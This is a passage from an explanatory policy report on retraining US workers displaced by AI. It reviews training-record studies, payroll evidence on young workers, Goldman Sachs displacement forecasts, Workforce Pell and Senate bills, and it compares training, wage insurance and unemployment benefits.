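Exposure also does not prove that AI caused a job loss. The survey answers go back to 2016, so researchers can check whether people from the same occupations already took a month longer to find work before companies adopted generative AI. If they did, something else must explain the delay. Separately, employers cited AI in 120,136 job cuts announced through September, about 21% of the total, but they may find it easier to blame AI than weak sales.

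### Training records for AI-exposed workers

The most detailed evidence on how AI-exposed workers fare after training covers an earlier period, from 2012 to 2023. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) assembled about 1.67 million records of training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act and its predecessor, the law under which the programmes in Mathematica's trial ran. The records give the occupation each person left, the one they trained for and the one they entered, along with their earnings for three quarters before the programme and three after.

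Hyman and colleagues called an occupation highly exposed if it scored above the median for "suitability for machine learning". For this 2017 rating, seven people judged how well a machine could do each of an occupation's tasks. Highly exposed trainees were often customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks. The least exposed trainees tended to be manual workers such as movers, packagers and industrial truck drivers, according to an interview published by Harvard (2025).

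People in the comparison group had received only job-search help from a related public programme. Hyman and colleagues paired each trainee with one such person who had left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupational group and had a similar level of AI exposure. They also matched the pairs as closely as possible on age, sex, education, location and receipt of benefits.

Trainees from highly exposed occupations went on to earn about $1,470 (roughly 14%) more per quarter than their matched counterparts, in 2010 dollars. This gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations, which implies that those trainees gained nearly $2,000 per quarter.

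#### How far to trust the estimate

The pairs had similar earnings before the programme, although Hyman and colleagues did not match on earnings. This serves as a placebo test and is a good sign, but the earnings history covers only three quarters. Caseworkers decide who may enter training, so enrolment depends somewhat less on the worker's own drive. However, the study could not use the examiner method because the records do not identify the caseworkers. Even after matching, trainees were more likely to have some work when they entered the programme, and people who already have some work may do better with or without a course.

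Mathematica's trial cannot settle the matter, because its results for each extra trainee are compatible with both a gain of $1,470 a quarter and a loss. Hyman and colleagues describe their short-run gains as large compared with those in earlier research.

The main sample contains only people with some earnings in all six quarters, which excludes anyone who finished a course and then went a whole quarter without work. The estimate therefore measures training's effect on the pay of people who had jobs, and it cannot be used to test the April study's result on repeat unemployment. When Hyman and colleagues relaxed the restriction, the earnings gains hardly changed. Incomplete occupation codes reduced the sample much more, to about 108,000 matched cases, though people with missing codes looked similar to the rest.

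#### Training for AI-intensive work

Trainees who aimed for a highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the $1,470 average for trainees from highly exposed jobs. Hyman and colleagues call such occupations "AI-intensive". A cashier who trained as an office clerk would count as aiming for one, even without learning to build or use AI.

The 29% shortfall probably understates how much the choice of destination mattered, because the $1,470 average includes people who aimed for exposed work themselves. If they made up half of that group and gained $1,040 each, the other half would have gained about $1,900, and the shortfall would be 45%. But part of the shortfall may reflect who chose which course, since people who train for a licensed trade may have more savings or better contacts than people who train for office work.

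Hyman and colleagues extended the records to 2024 in a revised version and found that the quarterly gain for workers from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to new courses in skills that complement AI. Their first version had emphasised the tight labour market, in which employers short of staff would take a chance on someone with a new certificate. Both explanations may be right, since changing occupation is easier when employers need staff.

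Displaced workers have since faced a harder job market. The government survey counted 7.4 million people who lost jobs in 2023–2025, up from 6.3 million in 2021–2023. Of the long-serving workers who lost full-time jobs and found new ones, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62%. If the shortage of workers produced most of the $3,000 gain, someone who finishes a course today should expect a smaller gain.

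#### What "retrainable" means

Hyman and colleagues estimate that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable". An occupation qualifies if trainees who leave it move, on average, into work that is both better paid and more exposed to AI than the work their matched counterparts find. To rank occupations, they built an index that works roughly like this:

*score = sum over new occupations of (weight × extra change in AI exposure × extra earnings gain)*

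"Extra" means beyond the change for the matched worker. The earnings gain is scaled from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best, so that two negative numbers can't multiply into a positive score.

When workers move into jobs less exposed to AI, the formula lowers their old occupation's score more if their earnings gain is larger. Suppose two office clerks both move into work that is one unit less exposed. One becomes a nurse and has an earnings gain of 0.9 on the scale, while the other becomes a packager and has a gain of 0.2. Before weighting, the nurse adds −0.9 to the score for office clerks and the packager adds −0.2. The index therefore ranks occupations by how well people move from them into AI-exposed work, not by how well they recover after losing a job.

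Only three broad occupational groups had positive scores: legal work, computing and mathematics, and arts, design and media. People already use AI heavily for tasks in these fields. The success of a paralegal's retraining for more of this work depends on whether AI continues to assist the people who do it or replaces them.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) gives a less favourable account of the same public system. It found that the programme rarely raised workers' skill level and that a significant share of participants went back to their previous field. Good outcomes were mostly due to higher wages, and some of that increase may have been a rebound from unusually low pay. Hyman and colleagues compared trainees with matched workers whose pay had also dropped, so the gains in their study are harder to dismiss as a rebound.

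Hyman and colleagues found that only a small share of trainees stayed in exactly the same occupation. Many could still have returned to the same field. A billing clerk who becomes a payroll clerk, for example, changes occupation but stays in clerical work.

### Which workers can adapt

The people in these training records mostly had modest incomes before they enrolled, averaging about $40,000 a year in 2010 dollars. Manning and Aguirre (2026) studied the wider workforce in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* They scored 300 occupations, which employ about 92% of US workers, on characteristics that help people change jobs, a measure they call adaptive capacity.

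Occupations more exposed to AI tend to have higher adaptive capacity. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 3.3 million, or 2.5% of the workforce studied, have low capacity and are concentrated in clerical, administrative support and assistant roles. The remaining workers, about 7.5 million, fall between these two groups.

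These counts depend heavily on how the index is built. In a January 2026 draft, Manning and Aguirre used 356 occupations and estimated that 6.1 million exposed workers had low capacity, nearly twice the current figure. The index also gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so a 60-year-old office clerk in a small town is rated the same as a 25-year-old clerk in Chicago.

Adaptive capacity is a prediction of how well people would cope, and it does not show who would benefit from retraining. A worker with savings and widely useful skills may not need a course, while a clerk with neither may need one badly but be unable to go a year without pay. Hyman and colleagues' records are most informative about workers like the clerk, because many of their trainees were office clerks, cashiers and customer service staff. The records are much less informative about the 23.9 million better-placed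 workers, many of whom presumably have higher salaries to lose.

Another reason for caution about this larger group is that changing jobs is harder when many people with similar skills lose work at once. An accountant may have good prospects when one firm closes, but weaker prospects if accountants, analysts and bookkeepers are all applying for the remaining jobs.

### Whether abstract work is still a safe destination

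According to Mei and Rindels, retraining protected people from earlier technologies because it moved them into abstract work. That move may protect workers less now, judging by the ratings in Hyman and colleagues' study. The 2017 rating is high for occupations with a lot of routine mental work, such as filing and data entry. A newer rating, based on how many tasks a language model could speed up by at least half, is also high for occupations with non-routine mental work. An office clerk who retrains as a financial analyst could therefore move to a job that is safer by the 2017 rating but riskier by the newer one.

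This also limits what the earnings gains can show. Hyman and colleagues' original results rely mainly on the older rating, which can count a move into analytical work as a move away from AI. Some of the successful trainees may have entered jobs that language models can now do.

Exposure to AI does not always reduce employment. Economists at Goldman Sachs combined exposure scores with a measure of complementarity, which is how far AI helps workers instead of replacing them. Fortune (2026) reports that insurance claims clerks and bill collectors scored high for substitution because AI can handle most of their core tasks. Lawyers, physicians and construction managers scored high for assistance because their work still needs human judgement, specialist expertise or someone physically present.

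AI can increase employment in an occupation it makes more productive. Goldman Sachs argues that AI assistance can lower the cost of each unit of output and so raise demand. But demand has to rise considerably. If AI cuts the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract from ten hours to six, clients must order two thirds more contracts to keep the same number of lawyers busy. That may happen where many people currently go without legal advice. It is less likely for company tax returns, because a company files the same number however cheap they become.

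Payroll records give some support to both views. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, examined monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 million and 5 million US employees. It used data on how people use the AI model Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment fell among young workers in occupations where AI mostly does the task. It was flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly helps, especially for experienced workers.

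They also distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is formal knowledge that people can learn from textbooks or written procedures. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, mentoring and repeated contact with real cases. Employment declined for young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and grew for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

This is a problem for retraining because classroom courses mostly teach codified knowledge. A 45-year-old insurance clerk who completes a course in data analysis, for example, may have 20 years of experience in insurance but none in the new occupation, and AI can already do many of the exercises in the course. Some of that insurance experience may still help, for instance in spotting a suspicious claim in the data. The payroll study groups workers by age, not by years in their current occupation, so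 it cannot show whether employers would treat the clerk as experienced or as a beginner.

This should be less of a problem for training that includes practice. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* found that employer-led programmes, particularly apprenticeships, were most strongly associated with good outcomes. Employers choose their apprentices, so selection may explain part of the advantage. But apprentices also gain experience that graduates of classroom courses lack.

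AI may also create new kinds of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment and real wages kept rising through earlier waves of technology because people could move into other kinds of work. The argument is weaker for AI because it can learn a wide range of tasks, and so may take over many of the new ones too. It is stronger for tasks that require a person to be present or to take responsibility for a decision.

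Some of the jobs that AI has created so far are physical. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. Although the new jobs outnumber the layoffs, they may not go to the people who were laid off. A laid-off claims clerk would need long training to become an electrician and might have to move. Construction work on a data centre also ends when the building is finished. Retraining for a trade is possible, but it differs from the move into analytical jobs that Mei and Rindels described.

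On this evidence, abstract work alone no longer makes a job a safe destination. Jobs that combine analysis with practical experience, personal judgement or physical presence look more secure. Many of the clearest examples, such as physician and lawyer, are out of reach for displaced workers because a short vocational course cannot qualify them. Nursing, one of the occupations Project QUEST trained people for, is more realistic, although even that took participants about two years of support.

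### Fewer young people hired

Payroll records suggest that layoffs are not the main way AI-exposed work is shrinking for young people. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with 15% below in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

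The 19% is the gap in employment between the more exposed occupations and the less exposed ones, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Since November 2022, employment of this age group had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If each group had started with 100 workers, the first would now have 89 and the second 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of the gap is growth that the more exposed occupations did not share.

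The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more left. Suppose a company has 100 junior analysts, and each year 30 of them resign, are promoted or pass the age of 25. If the company normally hires 30 replacements but now hires only 20, it will have 90 juniors after a year without having dismissed anyone. The people it would have hired do not appear in either Goldman Sachs study, because they had no job to lose. Mei can therefore find smaller delays for younger displaced workers even though the payroll records show young people doing worse.

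In their summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks after adjustment for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. However, it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and the losses are concentrated where AI does tasks instead of assisting with them. These last two patterns make AI a plausible contributor, but its share remains unknown.

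In Goldman Sachs' October research on 25 occupations that technology had hit hard, earlier technologies, unlike AI so far, mainly raised separations, which include both dismissals and resignations. According to 赵, annual separation rates rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. AI may differ in this respect, or its effects may still be at an early stage. Only 23% of US establishments had built AI into any of their regular work, and companies tend to automate faster when the economy weakens, so more layoffs of experienced workers could follow.

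Retraining addresses layoffs better than it addresses a shortage of entry-level jobs. An experienced worker who loses a job in a declining occupation can retrain for another, as the gains from moving into less exposed work suggest. But that worker usually has to start in a junior position, so retraining helps little if employers in the new occupation have stopped hiring beginners. Someone considering a programming course, for instance, needs to know how many junior programmers local employers still hire, as well as how much experienced ones earn.

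Recent graduates have no old occupation to leave, and many have just finished several years of study. They need experience rather than more codified knowledge, so an apprenticeship or a paid placement, such as the six-month internship in the Year Up programme, helps them more directly than another classroom course. Students can also respond before they graduate, and Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs found them increasingly choosing majors that lead to less exposed jobs with stronger growth.

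Even a good course does not by itself create vacancies. If 100 graduates compete for 80 junior posts, training can change who gets hired, but 20 will still miss out. That number will fall only if some graduates train for occupations with staff shortages, or if their training makes it worthwhile for companies to hire more beginners.

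## What the evidence implies for policy

The public retraining system for American workers is small compared with the job losses Goldman Sachs forecasts. A government that wants to act on the April study has to choose whom to train, what to train them for, and how much to spend on other kinds of help.

### Forecast job losses and training capacity

In August 2025, the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated that widespread use of AI could displace 6% to 7% of US workers, within a range of 3% to 14%. By June 2026, Briggs put the figure at about 9%, or 15 million people over ten years. Both estimates assume AI will eventually raise productivity by 15% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

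The forecast rose because the method changed, so the increase is not evidence that Goldman Sachs had come to think AI more disruptive. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), the earlier forecast was based on how many people were unemployed, while the new one is based on how many leave their jobs. Someone who loses a job and starts another a week later counts as a job separation but adds little to unemployment. In the historical results that 赵 reports, a technology that raised productivity by 1% raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at its peak and job separations by a total of 0.5 to 0.6 points. Multiplying the top of each range by 15 gives 6% and 9%, close to the two forecasts.

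On a Goldman Sachs podcast, Briggs said that unemployment would rise by less than one percentage point in any year if the losses were spread over a decade, and that new jobs would eventually absorb the displaced workers. On the same podcast, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu predicted net job losses of "less than two to four percent" within five years, and larger ones later if companies keep investing mainly in AI that replaces people. Acemoglu's figure is net of new jobs, unlike Briggs's 9%, so their estimates are closer than they appear.

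Fifteen million people over ten years is 1.5 million a year. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act funded training for 37,119 dislocated workers, about 2.5% of that yearly figure, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2024 Participants Served Among Core WIOA Programs*. The Act's programmes for other adults and for young people trained another 144,462, but those places mostly serve people with different problems. Of the dislocated workers who came to the programme for help, only one in five received any training.

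Many displaced workers would find new jobs without retraining. If one in five of the 1.5 million displaced workers took a course, the system would need 300,000 training places a year, about eight times the present number for dislocated workers. At $7,500 a place, the median yearly training cost under Trade Adjustment Assistance, they would cost $2.25 billion a year before any income support.

### Laws and proposals in late 2026

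The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) remains the main federal law on training for jobseekers. The U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to approve new workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which combined training with extended benefits, since a termination clause in the law took effect on 1 July 2022. By March 2025, petitions covering 192,296 workers were still undecided, according to the department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). That is five times the number of dislocated workers who trained under WIOA in a year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) would revive the programme and let a single worker file a petition.

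The newest source of money for retraining is Workforce Pell. Pell Grants help low- and moderate-income students pay for college, and until July 2026 they covered only courses of at least 15 weeks. They can now also pay for courses of eight to just under 15 weeks at accredited institutions. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Workforce Pell Grant Provisions* (2026), people with a bachelor's degree can qualify but those with a graduate credential cannot, so a laid-off accountant with a master's degree would be ineligible.

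Workforce Pell has started slowly. When it opened, only 12 states had set up a way for colleges to apply (Nadworny, 2026, *'Workforce Pell' kicks off, but colleges find that few programs qualify*). By 24 November, the federal government had approved about three dozen courses in eight states. The first two trained emergency medical technicians in Iowa and medical assistants in Indiana. Michigan colleges put forward 42 courses, and the state passed three on for federal approval; the other 39 fell short of the rules on completion and job placement (Kozlowski, 2026, *3 Michigan training programs pass first step for new federal grant*).

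Three Senate bills from the second half of 2026 respond directly to AI. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a national board to support training for workers affected by AI and other new technology. In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI (Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) focuses on unemployment benefits but includes a title on "transition wages for retraining". Each bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

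Congress also lacks good information on how AI affects work. In July, a bipartisan pair of senators was pressing for more and better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

### When a course pays for itself

The largest cost of a full-time course is usually the pay a worker gives up to attend it. Suppose the earlier worker with the $50,000 job would earn $48,000 a year, or $4,000 a month, in the next job, and each month of study delays that job by a month. A short course lasts three months and costs $2,000, while a long one lasts two years and costs $15,000.

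The benefit over ten years depends on what Mei and Rindels meant by a lower probability of unemployment. If fewer people became unemployed again, the benefit is about $7,500, with $5,500 from higher wages and $2,000 from avoided unemployment. If each person was less likely to be out of work at any given time, the benefit is about $55,500.

| | Short course | Long course |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $2,000 | $15,000 |
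| Lost pay | $12,000 | $96,000 |
| Total cost | $14,000 | $111,000 |
| Net result if fewer people became unemployed again | −$6,500 | −$103,500 |
| Net result if people were less often out of work | +$41,500 | −$55,500 |

The table uses the same benefit for both courses because the press reports give only an average for all retraining. Long courses presumably teach more, so the table understates their benefit. The table also leaves out taxes, interest and the value of a steadier income.

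For the short course, the delay in starting the next job matters far more than the fee. If the April result refers to repeat unemployment, as seems more likely, the course breaks even over ten years only if that delay is less than about six weeks. On the more generous reading, the delay could be as long as 13 months. A $2,000 evening course that doesn't delay the next job pays for itself on either reading.

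The return on retraining also depends on the worker's age. A worker who keeps the extra $1,000 a year for 15 more years earns another $15,000, which turns the short course's loss of $6,500 into a gain of $8,500. A 35-year-old can count on those extra years, unlike a 55-year-old.

A two-year course has to raise pay by nearly $14,000 a year to recover its cost within a decade, more than twice the gain in the Project QUEST trial. Long full-time courses therefore suit young people and people with low pay, who give up less pay while studying.

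A one-year technical course looks better for a mid-career worker. Nine months of study would cost about $43,500 in fees and lost pay. Jacobson and colleagues' estimates for technical courses at Washington's community colleges suggest that pay would then rise by about $6,500 a year for men, recovering the cost in about seven years, and by $14,000 for women, recovering it in about three. These are the most encouraging numbers for experienced office workers, but they come from a non-randomised study of people who lost jobs in the early 1990s.

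Grants and benefits shift some of these costs from workers to taxpayers. If the government covers the fees and half the lost pay, the short course costs the worker $6,000 and taxpayers $8,000. The worker then makes a small profit even on the less generous reading.

### Whom to serve

The case for public help is strongest for workers whose occupation is shrinking and whose skills few other employers want. In the April study, these workers had lasting losses, while other displaced workers returned to work at close to their old pay. The Danish caseworker study also found that training produced larger gains for people whose jobs were exposed to offshoring. The evidence for giving this group priority is moderately strong, although neither result comes from a randomised trial.

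Aid should not require proof that AI caused the job loss, as Trade Adjustment Assistance required for imports, because AI's role is harder to trace. A company that buys an AI system, loses a client and dismisses ten clerks may not know which event led to the dismissals. A simpler rule would cover everyone who loses a job in an occupation where employment is falling, whatever the employer's reason. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* goes further and argues for a stronger safety net after a job loss "for any reason".

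Deciding eligibility by occupation also has a weakness, because official employment data arrive late and occupations are broad. A programme that waited for five years of decline would miss the first people to lose their jobs. The government could instead accept workers from any occupation whose vacancies had fallen sharply in their area, but this might include some who would soon have been rehired anyway.

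Age limits on subsidised retraining would be hard to justify on present evidence. Older workers have fewer years to recover the cost of a course, but they also take longer to find work without retraining. In Project QUEST, participants who joined at 35 or over appeared to gain more than average. Capping the length of subsidised courses for people near retirement makes more sense than excluding them.

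### When to start

None of the studies settles how soon after a job loss people should begin retraining. The press reports on the April study, for example, do not compare people who started early with those who started late.

Retraining everyone as soon as they lose their jobs would waste places on people who are about to find work. But waiting until they have been unemployed for a year would leave them without benefits during the course. In a state that pays 26 weeks of benefits, a worker has to begin a 13-week course by the thirteenth week to finish before benefits end.

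A reasonable compromise is to give everyone job-search help immediately and decide about training within the first two or three months. A bank teller whose local branches are all closing could enrol sooner, since more searching is unlikely to lead to the same kind of job. The evidence for this approach is weak because it is based more on reasoning about costs than on any direct test.

### Recessions and automatic funding

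The evidence on timing across the business cycle is better. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs "remained stable during expansions but declined sharply during downturns". Lichtenberg reports that this share fell in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. In the 25 occupations that technology hit hard, each additional percentage point of national unemployment was associated with a further 4% fall in employment over five years. The April study also found that people displaced in a recession were harmed more.

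The average number of displacements per year can be a poor guide to how many training places are needed. If half of the 15 million forecast displacements fell evenly across two recession years, 3.75 million people would lose their jobs in each year, about a hundred times the number of dislocated workers who now train annually.

Congress sets training budgets in advance and seldom knows when a recession will start. Funding was unusually low during Mathematica's trial, for example, even though unemployment was high. By the time lawmakers agree on emergency money and colleges hire teachers, many people who lost jobs early in the recession will have used up their benefits. A law that released more money automatically when unemployment rose would avoid the delay.

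Training also costs less in a recession. If the worker in the break-even example would have spent two of the three months looking for a job anyway, the short course delays work by only one month and costs $6,000 instead of $14,000. Even the smaller estimate of the benefit, $7,500, then exceeds the cost. But a worker may finish while employers are still not hiring, as participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance did after 2008. This risk is lower for longer courses that start early in a downturn.

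Under Wyden's bill, benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). After the 2001 recession, when many routine jobs disappeared for good, national unemployment peaked at 6.3%, well below that threshold. A trigger based on how fast unemployment is rising, or on layoffs in shrinking occupations, would extend benefits in a recession like that.

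Even if funding rises automatically in a downturn, good courses take time to set up. Programmes have to recruit instructors and arrange placements with employers before the downturn, so they need a permanent base from which to expand. The evidence strongly favours planning for a surge in need, but it is weaker on whether colleges could use the extra money well.

### Which courses to fund

Retraining has the best record in randomised trials when employers in a sector help design the course and recognise the certificate it leads to. Most of those trials involved low-wage workers, so the case for such courses is strong for them but only moderate for people leaving well-paid office jobs.

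Public programmes still often miss this target. Only 37.6% of the dislocated workers who trained under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act found work related to their training, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Statewide Performance Report WIOA Adult PY 2024*. The comparable figure was 41% in Mathematica's trial more than ten years earlier. The two measures may differ slightly, but they show no sign of improvement.

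German experience suggests that letting jobseekers choose freely is not enough. Since 2003, German caseworkers have given some unemployed people a training voucher to spend with a provider of their choice. *Employment and Earnings Effects of Awarding Training Vouchers in Germany* (Doerr, Fitzenberger and colleagues, 2017) compared recipients with similar unemployed people in administrative records. Recipients did worse for a long time after the award, and four to seven years later they were only slightly more likely to have a job and earned no more on average. The vouchers did help low-skilled people and those who used them for courses leading to a full vocational degree. The study depends on matching, so selection could affect the result, but as in the trials, substantial courses for people with few qualifications worked better than general access to training.

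Workforce Pell instead favours short courses. Hollingsworth (2026), in *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training*, lists truck driving, drawing blood, welding and IT support among the jobs that colleges want to prepare people for. Some of these are hard for AI to do, but a course of under 15 weeks seldom leads to the well-paid analytical work that Mei and Rindels credit for the benefit of retraining. The programme reduces this problem by requiring every approved course to earn academic credit towards at least one longer certificate or degree, so a medical assistant can later train as a nurse without starting again.

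Funders also need to consider which jobs a course prepares people for. Trainees from AI-exposed jobs gained less when they aimed for another exposed occupation. Checking local vacancies would catch the worst cases, such as a large programming course in a city where companies have stopped hiring junior programmers. Nobody can predict which occupations will be safe in ten years, but Trade Adjustment Assistance shows the risk of using public money to train people for jobs already in decline.

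### Supporting people while they train

The main obstacle to training is lost income, which free tuition does not replace. Hollingsworth describes a 26-year-old bartender in North Carolina who paid a $255 registration fee for an eight-week nursing-assistant course. The bartender also had to buy equipment, pay for a state exam and work half the usual hours. Someone earning $2,500 a month would lose $2,500 over two months at half pay, about ten times the fee.

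Wyden's bill would cover much more of this cost than a tuition grant does. States would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits, paying at least 75% of a worker's average weekly earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. A worker with steady pay of $50,000 would get about $721 a week, or $18,750 over 26 weeks, if the state maximum allows it. Twenty-six weeks of benefits would more than cover a 13-week course but only a quarter of a two-year one.

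In 2025, Singapore's SkillsFuture programme introduced a separate allowance to replace part of the income of people aged 40 and over while they take approved full-time courses. It pays half of a person's recent average income, up to S$3,000 a month, for a lifetime maximum of 24 months. An American equivalent would let many people take one-year technical courses they cannot now afford.

The evidence that income support helps people finish retraining is moderately strong. Students in Washington dropped out as their benefits ended, and Hyman estimated that Trade Adjustment Assistance, which extended benefits for people in training, produced large gains. But no trial has tested the same course with and without income support. Project QUEST paid tuition and provided counselling but did not pay a wage, so income is not the only kind of support that matters.

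### How to judge results

Programmes usually publish how many trainees found work, which doesn't show how many found work because of the training. In the latest federal results, 69.0% of dislocated workers had a job in the second quarter after leaving the programme. The figure was 66.8% for the much larger service that offers mainly job-search help. The 2.2-point difference could come entirely from the kinds of people each serves.

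Among dislocated workers, 72.8% of those aged 25 to 44 were employed in the second quarter, compared with 50.2% of those aged 60 and over, so a local office could improve its score by turning older people away. The government now publishes results for every local workforce board, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *WIOA Local Workforce Development Board Performance*. These results will help jobseekers only if comparisons between boards account for differences in the people they serve and their local job markets.

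Workforce Pell sets three tests for a course:

- At least 70% of participants must complete it within one and a half times its normal length.
- At least 70% of those who complete it must be employed in the second quarter afterwards.
- Tuition and fees must not exceed the amount by which graduates' median earnings are above 150% of the poverty guideline for a single person.

These tests are strict enough to have stopped most of the Michigan applications, but a course can pass them without helping anyone. If exactly 70% finish and 70% of those have jobs, only 49 of every 100 people who started finished and found work. Under the earnings test, a course could charge up to $12,000 if the poverty guideline is $16,000 and graduates earn $36,000. A former bookkeeper who earned $50,000 would count as a success at $36,000, even if she could have found a $45,000 job without the course.

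Judging courses too early can also mean rejecting ones that work, such as Project QUEST's, whose benefits took years to appear. A college that depends on six-month results has good reason to prefer easy placements to long courses with larger eventual gains.

A lottery offers a better test whenever a course has more applicants than places. The government could follow winners and losers through tax and benefit records for ten years, which would cost little compared with the training. Counting each person's separate spells of unemployment would test the April result directly, which no existing trial has done. The case for using a lottery is strong because studies without random assignment have repeatedly got even the direction of the effect wrong.

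### Wage insurance, benefits and job-search help

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers 50 and over could receive half of the gap between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. A worker who went from $50,000 to $42,000 would have received $4,000 a year. The payments rewarded people for taking a job early instead of holding out for their old salary.

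The best evidence comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), which uses the age limit as a natural experiment. It compares people who lost their jobs just after turning 50, who were eligible for wage insurance, with people who lost them just before. The eligible group returned to work faster and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The paper estimates that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments.

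This is better evidence than there is for most retraining programmes, and the scheme avoids the loss of pay during a course. But it covers people around 50 who lost jobs to trade, and it is closed to new applicants, along with the rest of Trade Adjustment Assistance. It also encourages people to accept lower-paid work, which may be the kind of downgrading that Mei and Rindels blame for lasting losses. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) estimates the cost of a related proposal for workers displaced by AI.

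Unemployment benefits protect people's spending while they look for work, but the usual worry is that they also prolong the search. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2012) tested this in *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle*, using data from Germany, where the length of benefits depends on exact age. People just old enough for longer benefits stayed out of work somewhat longer. This effect was no larger in recessions, when many more people would otherwise have run out of money. The result supports extending benefits automatically in a downturn, but it gives no reason to expect benefits alone to raise later pay.

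Job-search help is the cheapest of the four options and works the fastest. In Mathematica's trial, it raised earnings by a total of about $3,300 before the gain faded. It is worth offering to everyone first, but it does little for workers whose occupation has disappeared.

Retraining takes the longest to produce benefits, and its results vary the most. It is also the only one of these policies that can give someone the skills for a different occupation. A worker could combine several of them, for instance by taking a lower-paid apprenticeship while wage insurance covers part of the lost pay. No published trial compares all four policies for workers displaced by technology.

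### Whether retraining should come first

Supporters of retraining argue that the other policies do not address the cause of the problem. In the April study, workers displaced by technology fell further behind for years after returning to work, when unemployment benefits no longer cover them. A course can move them into a growing occupation, and if the gains last until retirement, it may help them more than repeated periods of income support. Many of the recent bills in Congress take this approach, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

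Critics who would prioritize income support point out that few displaced workers retrain. In Washington, only about 15% completed a course. Benefits also reach workers who don't retrain, and they do not require the government to guess which jobs AI will not affect. They also let people look for a better match instead of taking the first job available. The reply is that even generous benefits end after about a year, while the losses in the April study lasted ten years. Wage insurance partly answers this objection, but the American version paid benefits for only two years.

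Other critics argue that training mostly changes who gets a job, and that governments should create more jobs instead. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested for this effect in France by varying the share of young, educated jobseekers who received placement help across 235 local labour markets, from none to all. After eight months, those who received help were more likely to have found stable jobs, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where the job market was weak, so the overall net benefit was very small.

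That experiment tested placement help, which does not give people new skills. Part of the gain from technical courses in Washington was higher hourly pay, which does not take a job from another applicant. Training for occupations that are short of workers can also fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty. Briggs adds that the US economy already creates about 30 million jobs a year. A 5% increase would be 1.5 million, enough to match the forecast displacement.

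The objection is much stronger in a recession, when employers are not hiring and automation is likely to accelerate. Training alone would then leave many graduates competing for too few jobs. Spending that supports employment has to come first, while longer courses prepare people for the recovery. In a healthy job market, the evidence better supports offering income support and job-search help to everyone, and substantial courses to the smaller group whose occupation is disappearing, than putting most of the money into either training or benefits.

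Policymakers with a limited budget still have to choose between training, wage insurance and unemployment benefits. Under the terms of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a year of training and extended benefits cost about $22,500 per worker, so $1 billion would support about 44,000 people. The same amount would pay the maximum wage insurance to 100,000 people. Alternatively, it would pay 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, at the level in Wyden's bill, to about 53,000 workers who had earned $50,000 a year.
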